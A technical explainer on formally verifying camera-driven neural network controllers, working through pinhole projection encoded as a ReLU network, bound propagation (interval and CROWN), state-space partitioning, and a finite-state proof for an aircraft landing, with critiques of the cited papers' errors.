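# Verifying vision-based controllers by composing neural networks with camera projection and rendering models

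## Why a proof about a camera-driven controller needs a model of the camera

A vision-based controller is a program that turns camera images into commands, such as a steering angle for a car or a pitch rate for a landing aircraft. It usually is or contains a neural network. Formally verifying the controller means proving that the vehicle never enters a dangerous state, and often also that it reaches a desired one, from every starting state in a given set. Unlike simulations and test flights, which cover only the cases engineers try, a proof covers infinitely many, but it requires a mathematical description of every link between the vehicle's position and its next movement. The camera is the hardest link to describe. One family of methods uses geometry to express the camera and scene as an explicit function, then composes that function with the network and proves properties of the combination.

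### The closed loop

Vehicle, camera and controller form a cycle, the closed loop:

$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t),\, N(C(x(t)))\big)$$

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, studied this loop for an aircraft approaching a runway. The state $x(t)$ at time step $t$ consists of the aircraft's pitch angle, its position across the runway, its altitude and its position along the runway. The camera $C$ maps the state to an image, in their case 16 by 16 pixels, each either 0 or 1. The neural network $N$ takes the 256 pixel values and returns a command, the rate at which the aircraft should change its pitch. The dynamics $f$ then update the state. In their experiment the aircraft flies at 25 m/s and the loop runs ten times a second, so $f$ moves the aircraft 2.5 m in the direction of its nose and adds a tenth of the commanded rate to the pitch angle. The new state gives a new image, and the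 cycle repeats. A typical requirement is that the aircraft eventually reaches zero altitude with zero pitch, or that it never runs past the end of a 3,000 m runway.

Writing the camera as $C(x)$, a function of the state alone, assumes that the environment is fixed. Cai, Fan and Bak, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the camera a second argument for the environment, which includes the weather, the appearance of the car in front, and anything else on the road.

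Flight mechanics supplies the dynamics $f$, and the network $N$ is a file of weights, but the camera $C$ has no comparable ready-made description. Cai and colleagues even say that nobody knows how to model mathematically which images are possible in the real world from a given state.

### Why bounds on pixels do not describe a moving camera

Most tools for checking neural networks were built mainly to answer robustness queries. The user picks one image, lets every pixel change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, and asks whether any image in the resulting set changes the network's answer. The annual competition for these tools includes many such queries. In one image-classification benchmark that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, a single step on an 8-bit colour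 scale.

Allowing each pixel to change by up to $\varepsilon$ suits sensor noise but not camera motion. If an aircraft drifts far enough to shift a one-pixel-wide white line on dark asphalt by one pixel in the image, some pixels change from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and others from 1 to 0, so $\varepsilon$ must be 1 for the set of allowed images to include the new one. But with $\varepsilon$ at 1, the set contains every possible image, including a blank one and an upside-down runway, and no controller behaves sensibly on all of them. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) makes the same point about rotation, since a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, and a pixel bound wide enough to allow for that is vacuous.

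The pixel set also doesn't match the images that camera movement produces. It lets each pixel vary independently, but when the camera moves sideways, the whole line shifts at once. There are $2^{256}$ black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, but an aircraft drifting along one axis produces only a short sequence of them.

The competition includes a benchmark for camera motion, MetaRoom, in which networks classify objects in indoor scenes. Its proposers project a dense cloud of 3D points into images over a range of camera positions, record the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and give the tools these bounds. The range of camera movement is only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre of travel or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. The landing aircraft travels 2.5 m between two images, 250,000 times as far.

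In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) considered describing the realistic images directly for an aircraft taxiing along a runway, and concluded that this would require defining every array of pixels that looks like a runway. A range of positions is far easier to state, such as between 900 and 1,000 m from the threshold and at most 5 m off the centreline. A camera model converts that range into a set of images.

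### From a point on the runway to a pixel

The pinhole camera model sends a 3D point to the image point where its line of sight crosses the image plane. Let $P$ be a point in the scene, $q$ the position of the camera and $R$ the rotation matrix for its orientation. Position and orientation together make up the camera's pose. Translation and rotation first express the point in the camera's own frame, with $X$ to the right, $Y$ up and $Z$ straight ahead:

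$$(X, Y, Z) = R\,(P - q)$$

For an aircraft that pitches its nose up by an angle $\theta$ and neither rolls nor turns, this comes to

$$X = \Delta_x,\qquad Y = \cos\theta\,\Delta_y - \sin\theta\,\Delta_z,\qquad Z = \sin\theta\,\Delta_y + \cos\theta\,\Delta_z,$$

where $\Delta_x, \Delta_y, \Delta_z$ are the components of $P - q$. Division by the depth $Z$ then gives the position in the image:

$$u = u_0 + F\,\frac{X}{Z},\qquad v = v_0 - F\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

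The image centre is $(u_0, v_0)$, and the minus sign is needed because image rows are numbered from top to bottom. $F$ is the focal length in pixels, which equals the physical focal length times the number of pixels per metre of sensor. The coordinates are then rounded down, so the point falls in pixel $(\lfloor u \rfloor, \lfloor v \rfloor)$, provided that $Z$ is positive and the pixel lies inside the image.

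Suppose a level aircraft has a forward-facing camera with a focal length of 400 pixels, and a runway corner is 20 m to the right and 1,000 m ahead. The corner appears 400 × 20 / 1,000 = 8 pixels to the right of the image centre. At 500 m, it appears 16 pixels to the right. If the aircraft descends steadily from 100 m to 50 m over that distance, the corner stays 40 pixels below the centre, so the sideways movement is the only change in its image position that shows the runway is getting closer.

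The image changes faster with distance as the aircraft gets closer. From 1,000 m out, the aircraft has to fly 111 m before the corner moves from 8 pixels to 9. From 500 m, it has to fly only 29 m before the corner moves from 16 to 17. Turning has a much larger effect, since one degree to the side shifts everything near the image centre by about 7 pixels.

Two steps of this calculation are hard for verification tools. Division by depth is a curved function, while the networks that the tools handle best compute only piecewise-linear ones. Rounding makes the image jump while the position changes smoothly. The formula also requires the point $P$ as an input, so the proof needs a scene model, which lists everything that the camera can record. This model can be as simple as the two edges of a runway, which a neural network with hand-set weights can draw, or as detailed as a photorealistic reconstruction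 of a real place.

### Proving something about a whole set of states

Once $C$ is explicit, the camera and controller together form a single function from state to command, the composed network $N(C(x))$. For the landing aircraft, its input is four numbers instead of 256 pixels. One can then check whether $N(C(x))$ is an acceptable command for every state $x$ in a set $S$, and feed the possible commands into $f$ to determine which states the aircraft can reach next.

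Computing the exact set of reachable states is usually infeasible, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set (often a box) that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. If this set contains no unsafe states, the aircraft cannot reach one. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the aircraft may be unable to reach any of them.

A method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false in the model analysed. A proof that assumes the wrong runway width can therefore be sound but no use at that runway. A method is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query. Methods built on over-approximation are normally sound but not complete, as Santa Cruz and Shoukry say theirs is. Completeness can require a lot of computation. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness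 Certification with General Activation Functions* that finding the smallest harmful change to an input is NP-complete for the common ReLU networks, and that an early complete solver could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. Tools have improved a good deal since then, and the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per query on networks of that size.

Even when a verification method is mathematically sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. Of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, eight returned at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The winning tool had one such result and the worst had 955. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while networks run in finite-precision arithmetic, so a verdict very close to the limit can depend on the software that runs the network.

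### Passing bounds through a network

A ReLU network alternates between an affine step, which multiplies the incoming values by fixed weights $W$ and adds constants $b$, and the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative values with zero. Bound propagation passes ranges through these operations instead of single numbers.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest version. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) write each range as a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$. An affine step turns these into $W\mu + b$ and $|W|\,r$, and the ReLU acts on each end of the range separately. The computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

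A small example shows the procedure and its weakness. Suppose an aircraft is 1,000 m from a light on the runway centreline and somewhere between 0 and 5 m to the left of that line. Call this distance $d$. With a focal length of 400 pixels, the light appears $s = 0.4d$ pixels right of the image centre, so $s$ lies between 0 and 2 (rounding left aside). Let a two-neuron network turn $s$ into a steering command $y$, positive towards the centreline:

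$$h_1 = \max(0, s),\qquad h_2 = \max(0, s-1),\qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The command grows with the offset until it reaches 1 and then stays there, so its true range is 0 to 1. Interval propagation puts $h_1$ between 0 and 2. It puts $h_2$ between 0 and 1, because $s - 1$ lies between −1 and 1. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is a valid over-approximation, but it includes negative commands, which would steer the aircraft away from the runway. No actual offset produces a negative command. A command of −1 would require $h_1 = 0$, which happens only at $s = 0$, and $h_2 = 1$, which happens only at $s = 2$.

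Linear bounds avoid this by keeping each neuron's range as a function of the input. In CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, two straight lines enclose every ReLU whose incoming value $z$ can fall on either side of zero. If $z$ lies between $a < 0$ and $b > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{b\,(z - a)}{b - a}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. A ReLU whose input never changes sign is a straight line already and needs no enclosure. CROWN starts at the output and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight, until only the network's input remains in the formula.

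In the example, $h_1$ equals $s$, and $h_2$ lies between $\alpha(s-1)$ and $s/2$. Hence $y \ge s - s/2 = s/2$, which is never negative, and $y \le s - \alpha(s-1)$, which equals 1 when $\alpha = 1$. The bounds are now 0 and 1, the true range. With $\alpha = 0$, we would get only $y \le s$, and the upper bound would be 2. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, tunes such slopes by gradient ascent and splits the queries that remain undecided. Linear bound propagation combined with this kind of splitting currently performs best.

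Substituting the camera model $s = 0.4d$ into the linear bounds $s/2 \le y \le s$ gives $0.2d \le y \le 0.4d$, which bounds the command in terms of the aircraft's offset in metres. Suppose one unit of command moves the aircraft 1 m towards the centreline per step, so that the next offset is $d - y$. The interval result for $y$ puts that offset between −2 and 6 m, which doesn't rule out the aircraft drifting away. Even the exact command range of 0 to 1 gives −1 to 5 m if we ignore which command goes with which position. The linear bounds put the next offset between $0.6d$ and $0.8d$, which gives the exact range of 0 to 4 m. Cai and colleagues compared their method on an aircraft-taxiing system with a baseline that bounded the command first and the motion afterwards, one step at a time. Their method keeps state and command together and treats several steps as one large network. The baseline's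 final reachable set was 175% larger.

### Partitioning

The verifier can also tighten bounds by partitioning the state space into small cells and checking each one separately. If we split the example at $d = 2.5$ m, where $s = 1$, plain intervals give commands from 0 to 1 on the near half and from 0 to 2 on the far half, which eliminates the spurious negative commands. Halving the far half again lowers its upper bound to 1.5.

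The number of cells in a partition grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten divisions per axis, a taxiing aircraft whose state is two numbers needs 100 cells, while the 128-pixel image that the controller of Katz and colleagues receives needs $10^{128}$. The composed network helps largely because the partition covers positions and angles rather than pixels.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, label each cell of starting states satisfying, violating or unknown, and distinguish two causes of the unknown verdict. The cell may contain both safe and unsafe states, so that no single verdict can apply to all of it. Or its bounds may be too loose, which is common with cameras because a wide cell yields a wide range of images. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, their scheme splits loose cells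 along the state variable that most changes the controller's commands. Within a fixed computing budget, this left 8.18% of starting states unknown, while halving all four variables left 21.88%.

### Other ways to fill in the camera

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys alternatives to geometric camera models. Katz and colleagues trained an image generator on 10,000 simulator images and joined it to the controller in place of the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) has since settled over 80% of the state space of an emergency-braking system with colour images, using a learned renderer with extra inputs for physical conditions such as lighting. Such generators can imitate scenes too complex to model by hand, but the proof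 covers only the images they produce. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, do not model images. They fit a rule from true position to estimated position on sampled data, set its error margins so that the vehicle is provably safe, and then measure how often the real perception network stays within them. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a runtime correction derived from rules of this kind preserved safety in 73% of 45 cruise-control scenarios that had previously ended in violations. In the other 27%, the rule did not fully conform to the perception system. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that abstractions tested only on samples carry no formal guarantee, while Cai and colleagues defend learned models on the grounds that geometric ones do not extend to complex scenes. But an engineer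 can check a geometric model's assumptions, such as the width of the runway and the focal length of the lens, by measuring them.

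## Writing a pinhole camera's view of a runway as a neural network

NNLander-VeriF, by Santa Cruz and Shoukry, models a runway as only its left and right edges, two straight line segments of zero width that lie 40 m apart on flat ground and run for 3,000 m. The scene has no centreline, grass, horizon or other aircraft, and lighting and sensor noise do not affect the image. A pixel is 1 if an edge passes through it and 0 otherwise. Santa Cruz and Shoukry built a ReLU network that outputs this image and set its weights by hand from the fixed positions of the pixel corners, so it needs no training. It forms the camera half of the composed network.

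The same group later enlarged the image from 16 by 16 pixels to 640 by 480 in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023). In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026), they replaced the lines with flat shapes built from polygons, such as road signs.

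### Moving the division out of the network

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that ReLU networks can compute all continuous piecewise linear functions and no others. Division by depth follows a smooth curve, so a ReLU network cannot compute it exactly.

Suppose a camera has a focal length of 40 pixels and the runway edge is 20 m to the right. The near end of the edge then appears 800/Z pixels to the right of the image centre, where Z is its distance ahead in metres, which gives 4 pixels at 200 m and 2 pixels at 400 m. A straight line between those two values gives 3.17 pixels at 283 m, but the correct figure is 2.83. An error of a third of a pixel is enough to light the wrong pixel. Adding a breakpoint near 275 m brings the worst error below 0.09 pixels. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) gives a construction that needs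 roughly one neuron per piece for a function of one variable, so adding pieces takes few neurons. But the error never reaches zero, so a sound proof would have to widen every projected point to allow for it.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the approximation by changing the network's input. Instead of the aircraft's pitch and position, the network receives the image positions of the two ends of a runway edge. Write $n$ for the near end and $m$ for the far end, and use the camera-frame coordinates $X, Y, Z$ from the pinhole formula:

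$$z_1 = u_0 + F\frac{X_n}{Z_n},\quad z_2 = v_0 - F\frac{Y_n}{Z_n},\quad z_3 = u_0 + F\frac{X_m}{Z_m},\quad z_4 = v_0 - F\frac{Y_m}{Z_m}$$

These values are not rounded. A pinhole camera projects straight lines to straight lines, so the two end points determine the image of everything between them. The other runway edge has its own coordinates. Converting the aircraft state to $z$ still requires the division, but the network verifier does not handle that conversion.

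A proof about $z$ applies to the aircraft only if each $z$ corresponds to a single aircraft state. Santa Cruz and Shoukry say that the change of coordinates is bijective but omit the proof. The claim holds when the aircraft is to one side of the edge, because the known length of the runway fixes the scale. It fails when the aircraft is directly above the edge or its extension. Both ends of the edge then appear in the centre column of the image, so $z_1 = z_3 = u_0$, and only $z_2$ and $z_4$ are left to determine pitch, altitude and distance. An aircraft that stays between the two edges never reaches such a position.

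### The fifth coordinate

The network still has to determine which pixels the runway edge passes through. Santa Cruz and Shoukry treat each pixel as a square and check whether the edge crosses any of its four sides. Rounding would not work because it is discontinuous.

They use a standard test from computational geometry. For three points $p$, $q$ and $r$, the orientation value

$$(q_x - p_x)(r_y - p_y) - (q_y - p_y)(r_x - p_x)$$

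is positive if $r$ lies on one side of the line through $p$ and $q$, negative if it lies on the other, and zero if it lies on the line. Two segments cross when the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. Let one side of a pixel run from corner $A$ to corner $B$. The positions of the runway edge's two ends relative to that side are

$$O_1 = (A_y - B_y)\,z_1 + (B_x - A_x)\,z_2 + A_xB_y - A_yB_x$$

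$$O_2 = (A_y - B_y)\,z_3 + (B_x - A_x)\,z_4 + A_xB_y - A_yB_x$$

The corners of a pixel never move, so both formulas are affine in $z$ and a network layer can compute them exactly. The position of corner $A$ relative to the runway edge is harder, because now the line itself is unknown:

$$O_3 = (z_3 - z_1)(A_y - z_2) - (z_4 - z_2)(A_x - z_1)$$

This multiplies unknowns together, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly either. But when we multiply out the brackets, the two $z_1z_2$ terms cancel:

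$$O_3 = -A_y z_1 + A_x z_2 + A_y z_3 - A_x z_4 + (z_1z_4 - z_2z_3)$$

The only products left are in the final bracket, which is the same for every pixel because it contains no pixel corner. Santa Cruz and Shoukry calculate it once, outside the network, and supply it as a fifth input, $z_5 = z_1z_4 - z_2z_3$. Geometrically, it is twice the signed area of the triangle formed by the two end points and the image corner where the coordinates start. With $z_5$ supplied, $O_3$ is linear in the five inputs, and so is $O_4$, which has the same formula with $B$ in place of $A$.

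### Testing one pixel

ReLU units have no sign function, so the network compares signs through absolute values. The quantity

$$s(a,b) = |a| + |b| - |a+b|$$

is zero when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign. When their signs differ, it equals twice the smaller of the two magnitudes. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, since $|a| = \max(0,a) + \max(0,-a)$. The runway edge crosses the pixel's side if $s(O_1,O_2)$ and $s(O_3,O_4)$ are both positive, which is the same as saying that their minimum is positive. The minimum of two numbers is half their sum minus half the absolute value of their difference, so ReLUs can compute that too.

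Suppose, for example, that a level aircraft is 30 m above the ground on the extended centreline, 200 m before the runway. Its camera has 16 by 16 pixels, a focal length of 40 pixels and its centre at (8, 8). The near end of the right runway edge is 20 m to the right, 30 m down and 200 m ahead, so it appears at (12, 14). The far end is 3,200 m ahead and appears at (8.25, 8.375). The fifth coordinate is 12 × 8.375 − 14 × 8.25 = −15.

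If we count columns and rows from zero, the pixel in column 11, row 12 covers the square from (11, 12) to (12, 13). Its left side runs from $A$ = (11, 12) to $B$ = (11, 13). The right side of the pixel in column 9 of the same row runs from (10, 12) to (10, 13).

| | Column 11, row 12: left side | Column 9, row 12: right side |
|---|---|---|
| $O_1$ | −1 | −2 |
| $O_2$ | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| $O_3$ | 1.875 | −3.75 |
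| $O_4$ | −1.875 | −7.5 |
| $s(O_1, O_2)$ | 2 | 3.5 |
| $s(O_3, O_4)$ | 3.75 | 0 |
| Minimum | 2 | 0 |

The runway edge enters the column 11 pixel halfway down its left side and leaves through the bottom. Both sides score 2, so the pixel lights up. For the column 9 pixel, $O_1$ and $O_2$ have opposite signs because the ends of the runway edge lie to the left and right of the vertical line through 10. But both ends of the pixel's side on that line are on the same side of the runway edge, so the minimum is zero. The pixel's other two corners are also on that side of the runway edge, so all four of its sides score zero and it stays dark.

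The remaining step combines the results for the pixel's four sides. Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe taking the minimum over them. This works only if a crossing counts as a negative number, as it does in their version of the sign comparison, $|a+b| - |a| - |b|$. If a crossing counted as a positive number, the minimum would light a pixel only when the runway edge crossed all four sides. In the 2023 paper, where a crossing does count as a positive number, Santa Cruz and Shoukry take a minimum within each side, as in the table, and a last ReLU layer reduces the four results to one pixel value. Adding them is enough, since none is negative. In the example, the column 11 pixel gets 2 + 2 = 4.

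This encoding uses 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, including 48 for the absolute values in the sign comparisons. A 16 by 16 image therefore needs 68 × 16 × 16 = 17,408 neurons per edge, far more than the 256 in the controller that Santa Cruz and Shoukry verified. At 640 by 480, one edge needs about 20.9 million. The count per edge depends only on the number of pixels in the image, even though a thin line touches very few of them. In Santa Cruz and Shoukry's 2023 system, building the network and computing image masks from it at 640 by 480 took about 20 minutes for each of 27 cells.

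### Inputs that match no aircraft

Santa Cruz and Shoukry write that the network produces the same images as the pinhole camera. A proof would still be sound as long as the verifier's set of images always included the camera's image, even if it also included images the camera could never record.

The five coordinates introduce extra images of this harmless kind. A verifier works on boxes, in which every input varies independently, but $z_5$ depends entirely on the other four. If the end points in the example each move by up to half a pixel in either direction along both axes, $z_5$ ranges from −36.3 to 6.3. If $z_5$ can take any of those values with any pair of end points, $O_3$ for the corner (11, 12) ranges from about −42 to 46, but actual pairs of end points in the same box only produce values between about −2.8 and 6.6. Most of the box therefore matches no line. Including the second runway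 edge makes this worse, since ten coordinates then represent four state variables, and a box contains runways whose edges spread apart or pinch together.

These impossible inputs only loosen the result, as long as the boxes the verifier checks also cover all the possible ones. Covering them takes a lot of computation. Even if both end points stay inside a 16-pixel image, $z_5$ can be anywhere from −256 to 256, so a grid of cells one unit wide in all five coordinates would have about 33.5 million cells for a single runway edge. Nearly all of these cells would contain no aircraft state, but leaving out one that does would make the proof unsound.

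In the 2023 version, the network takes four coordinates and computes $z_1z_4 - z_2z_3$ in its first layer, so the range of the product depends on the cell. Because a multiplication layer is not a ReLU layer, Santa Cruz and Shoukry bounded the network's outputs by bounding its derivatives.

### A binary image jumps

The lit pixel in the example had the value 4, where the camera would record 1. Rescaling doesn't solve this, because the network's output changes even while the pixel should stay lit. If the aircraft moves to the right, the runway edge gets steeper in the image but keeps passing through the column 11 pixel until the aircraft is 2 m off the centreline, where the edge touches only the pixel's bottom left corner. The camera records a 1 up to that point and a 0 beyond it, but the network's output falls gradually, from 4 on the centreline to 3.5 at 1 m, 0.38 at 1.9 m, 0.04 at 1.99 m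 and 0 at 2 m.

No choice of weights can make a ReLU network match the binary image exactly over a range of poses in which the image changes. The network's output is a continuous function of pose, while pixels in the binary image jump between 0 and 1 as the camera moves smoothly.

This gap can make a proof unsound. At 1.99 m, the verifier would examine the controller's response to a pixel value of 0.04, but in flight the controller receives a 1 and may respond quite differently. The proof would cover the images the controller receives in flight only if the aircraft's software first converted camera images into the same graded values.

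A steep ramp such as $\min(1, 100\,s)$, where $s$ is the pixel's score, makes the network's output match the camera's more closely. ReLUs can compute this ramp, and in the example it gives the correct value except in the last 3 mm before the switch. But a sound method must also cover those 3 mm, and a steeper ramp would shrink that interval without eliminating it.

An actual threshold closes this gap, if the verifier can handle one. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) extends the verifier Marabou to sign functions, which jump between −1 and 1. Marabou encloses each jump in a trapezoid and splits the query into cases when necessary. For a pixel whose score $s$ lies between 0 and a maximum $S$, a similar enclosure bounds the pixel's value between $s/S$ and 1. Both possible pixel values satisfy these bounds at the jump, so the result is sound, but the bounds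 are loose for every pixel that might or might not be lit.

Santa Cruz and colleagues put an explicit threshold in the output layer of their 2026 network, and they call it a "quantization operator" from continuous poses to discrete images. But their error bounds assume that the network has a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much its output can change per unit of change in pose, and a function that jumps has no such limit. In the example, a pixel changes by 1 however short the movement across the 2 m mark.

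### Positions where the network draws the wrong picture

The network fails to draw the runway when the aircraft is far away. It lights a pixel only if a runway edge crosses one of the pixel's sides, so it misses an edge that lies wholly inside one pixel. In the example, at an altitude of 30 m, this happens to both runway edges once the aircraft is more than 1,200 m from the runway. The pinhole model then lights one pixel for each edge, while the network outputs a blank image. A proof that the controller behaves well on a blank image does not cover its behaviour when two pixels are lit, so this error can also make the proof unsound. Adding a test for whether an end point lies inside the pixel would fix the error, using only comparisons with the pixel's fixed borders.

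The network also omits a runway edge that runs exactly along the border between two columns of pixels. The orientation values of the corners on that border are zero, and the sign comparison does not count a zero as a crossing. This happens when the image has an even number of columns and the aircraft is level and directly above the edge. Counting zeros as crossings would light the pixels on both sides of the border, which is a safe over-approximation if the verifier lets each of those pixels be either 0 or 1.

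Once an aircraft has crossed the start of the runway, the near ends of both edges are behind the camera, where the pinhole formula no longer describes what the camera records. If the example aircraft is 10 m past the threshold and 30 m up, the formula puts the near end of the right edge at (−72, −112), beyond the top left of the image. The network then draws the edge rising from the far end of the runway into the sky, when it should run down towards the bottom right. The formulas are therefore valid only before the threshold, unless the model first cuts off the part of each edge that lies behind the camera.

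The 2022 paper's conversion from aircraft state to $z$ also mishandles pitch. The pinhole formula subtracts the camera's position from the runway point and then rotates the difference. As printed, the formulas of Santa Cruz and Shoukry rotate the runway point first and then add the aircraft's position. In their experiment, the near end of each edge has zero distance along the runway, so the rotation leaves it unchanged and its image position does not depend on pitch. With a real camera, raising the nose by five degrees in the example would move the near end from row 14 to row 17, off the bottom of the image. The printed formulas would be correct if the position were measured along the camera's axes, but the equations of motion use altitude and distance along the runway. A proof that combines the formulas with these equations therefore does not describe a real camera. Using $R\,(P - q)$ in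 the conversion corrects the error without changing the network's weights, because the network receives only the projected end points and their product term.

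## Proving a landing property with the combined network

The runway network, joined to the controller, gives the command for a single instant, but a landing lasts hundreds of time steps. To model the motion from one step to the next, Santa Cruz and Shoukry build a finite-state machine, a set of states and the transitions allowed between them. Each state represents a cell, a small range of image coordinates for the projected ends of the runway edges. The proof combines a model checker, which shows that no path through the machine breaks the landing requirement, with a network verifier, which shows that the controller's commands vary little enough within each cell for the machine to cover every real flight.

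### From cells to a finite machine

Santa Cruz and Shoukry compute the composed network's command at the centre $c_i$ of cell $i$, apply the dynamics for one time step, and add a transition from cell $i$ to the cell where the aircraft ends up. An aircraft elsewhere in cell $i$ starts from a different state and receives a different command, so the machine also needs transitions to all the other cells that such an aircraft could reach in that step.

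A growth bound on the dynamics supplies them. A system is incrementally forward complete if any two of its trajectories, $x$ under commands $u$ and $x'$ under commands $u'$, satisfy

$$\|x(t) - x'(t)\| \;\le\; \beta\big(\|x(0)-x'(0)\|,\,t\big) + \gamma\big(\|u-u'\|,\,t\big)$$

for some functions $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that are zero when the difference is zero and increase with it. In plain words, two aircraft that start close together and receive similar commands can only be so far apart after a given time. They are allowed to drift apart, so the aircraft need not be stable. The condition comes from Zamani, Pola and colleagues (2010), in *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions*, who used it to design controllers, such as one that steers a vehicle around obstacles. They proved that a machine with transitions widened by this bound can follow every trajectory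 of the real system to within a chosen precision.

For the landing aircraft, the two starting points differ by at most the cell radius $\varepsilon$. If $G$ is the composed network and $\tau$ the time step, the spread around the centre's successor is at most

$$\delta = \beta(\varepsilon, \tau) + \gamma\Big(\max_{z \in \text{cell } i} \|G(z) - G(c_i)\|,\; \tau\Big)$$

and the machine needs a transition to every cell within that distance. A cell counts as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. If no path through the widened machine reaches an unsafe cell, no flight in the model reaches an unsafe state.

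### Choosing the tolerance before checking the network

Computing the maximum in this formula exactly is NP-hard, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry found the upper bounds from existing tools too loose to be useful. They therefore replace the maximum with a guessed tolerance $\mu$, build the machine, and check the requirement. If it holds, they raise $\mu$ and build a new machine, which has more transitions, until the requirement fails. Then they use a network verifier to check, for each cell, whether every input in the cell produces a command within $\mu$ of the command at the centre. These checks can be just as hard in the worst case, but a verifier can stop as soon as rough bounds fall inside the tolerance, so a large $\mu$ makes most of them easy.

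In the earlier example, an aircraft $d$ metres to the left of the centreline receives a command $y$ equal to $0.4d$, up to a maximum of 1, and its next offset is $d - y$. Suppose the cells are 1 m wide and the aircraft must never be more than 5 m to the left. After one step, aircraft that started at offsets $d$ and $d'$ are at most $|d-d'| + |y-y'|$ apart, so the spread around the next offset from a cell's centre is $0.5 + \mu$, where $\mu$ is the tolerance on the command. The outermost cell runs from 4 to 5 m. At its centre, 4.5 m, the command is 1 and the next offset is 3.5 m, so the machine allows offsets up to $4 + \mu$. The requirement therefore holds for any tolerance below 1 and fails above it. The network passes the second check easily, because its command stays within 0.2 of the command at the cell's centre.

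The verifier should use the last tolerance $\mu$ for which the requirement held. Santa Cruz and Shoukry instead define $\mu_{\max}$ as the value at which the requirement no longer holds, and their printed algorithm raises $\mu$ once more after the failed check. Showing that a network stays within a tolerance that failed does not prove the requirement. The algorithm also overwrites its overall verdict at every cell, so the final verdict reflects only the last cell. Both mistakes are easy to correct in a program, but because of the first, it is unclear whether the largest value in the experiment passed.

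Mitra and colleagues describe another method that works in this order. It analyses the vehicle without the network, camera or environment and derives the weakest condition on the network's predictions that keeps the vehicle safe. Engineers can then test a network against that condition or check it during operation. Santa Cruz and Shoukry can try to prove their condition rather than only test it, because the camera model turns it into a question about a network's inputs and outputs.

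### The landing experiment

In symbols, the aircraft's motion follows a standard guidance model with position $p$ along the runway axis, altitude $a$, pitch $\theta$, speed $V$ = 25 m/s and time step $\tau$ = 0.1 s:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + V\tau\cos\theta_t,\qquad a_{t+1} = a_t + V\tau\sin\theta_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \tau u_t$$

The heading is fixed, so the controller changes only the pitch, by setting the pitch rate $u$ in radians per second. The controller has two layers of 128 neurons, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry trained it to imitate recorded landings. The 16 by 16 images come from a camera with a focal length of 400 mm.

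The grid covers three image coordinates, each from 0 to 16 in steps of 1, which gives $16^3$ = 4,096 cells. Three coordinates can be enough because only pitch, altitude and distance change. The network's remaining inputs depend on them, and a sound check must cover every value those inputs can take within each cell. If the aircraft could also drift sideways, the grid would need a fourth coordinate and 65,536 cells.

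Santa Cruz and Shoukry built seven machines, with the tolerance $\mu$ ranging from 0.1 to 1.1. Building and checking a machine with SAT4J, a solver for Boolean formulas, took 2,000 seconds for the smallest tolerance and 7,000 for the largest, so all seven took between 5 and 12 hours. PeregriNN, a network verifier that Shoukry helped develop, then took an average of 76 seconds per cell. At that rate, all 4,096 cells would take about 86 hours on one computer, and the four-coordinate grid would take 58 days. The cells are independent, so using more computers would cut the time proportionally.

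The paper's timing plots show 100 random cells and cells 1 to 500, at most 15% of the grid. Santa Cruz and Shoukry conclude that the network satisfies the requirement, but they do not say whether they ran PeregriNN on the other 3,500 or so cells. The proof must cover every one of those cells that an aircraft can enter.

Even a full set of checks would establish little about this controller, because a tolerance of 1.1 rad/s is very wide. In the landing that the paper illustrates, the pitch goes from 45 degrees to zero over 1,000 steps, an average of 0.008 rad/s, so the tolerance is about 140 times the average rate. A controller would pass in every cell if all its commands lay within a band 1.1 rad/s wide, regardless of how it responded to the runway.

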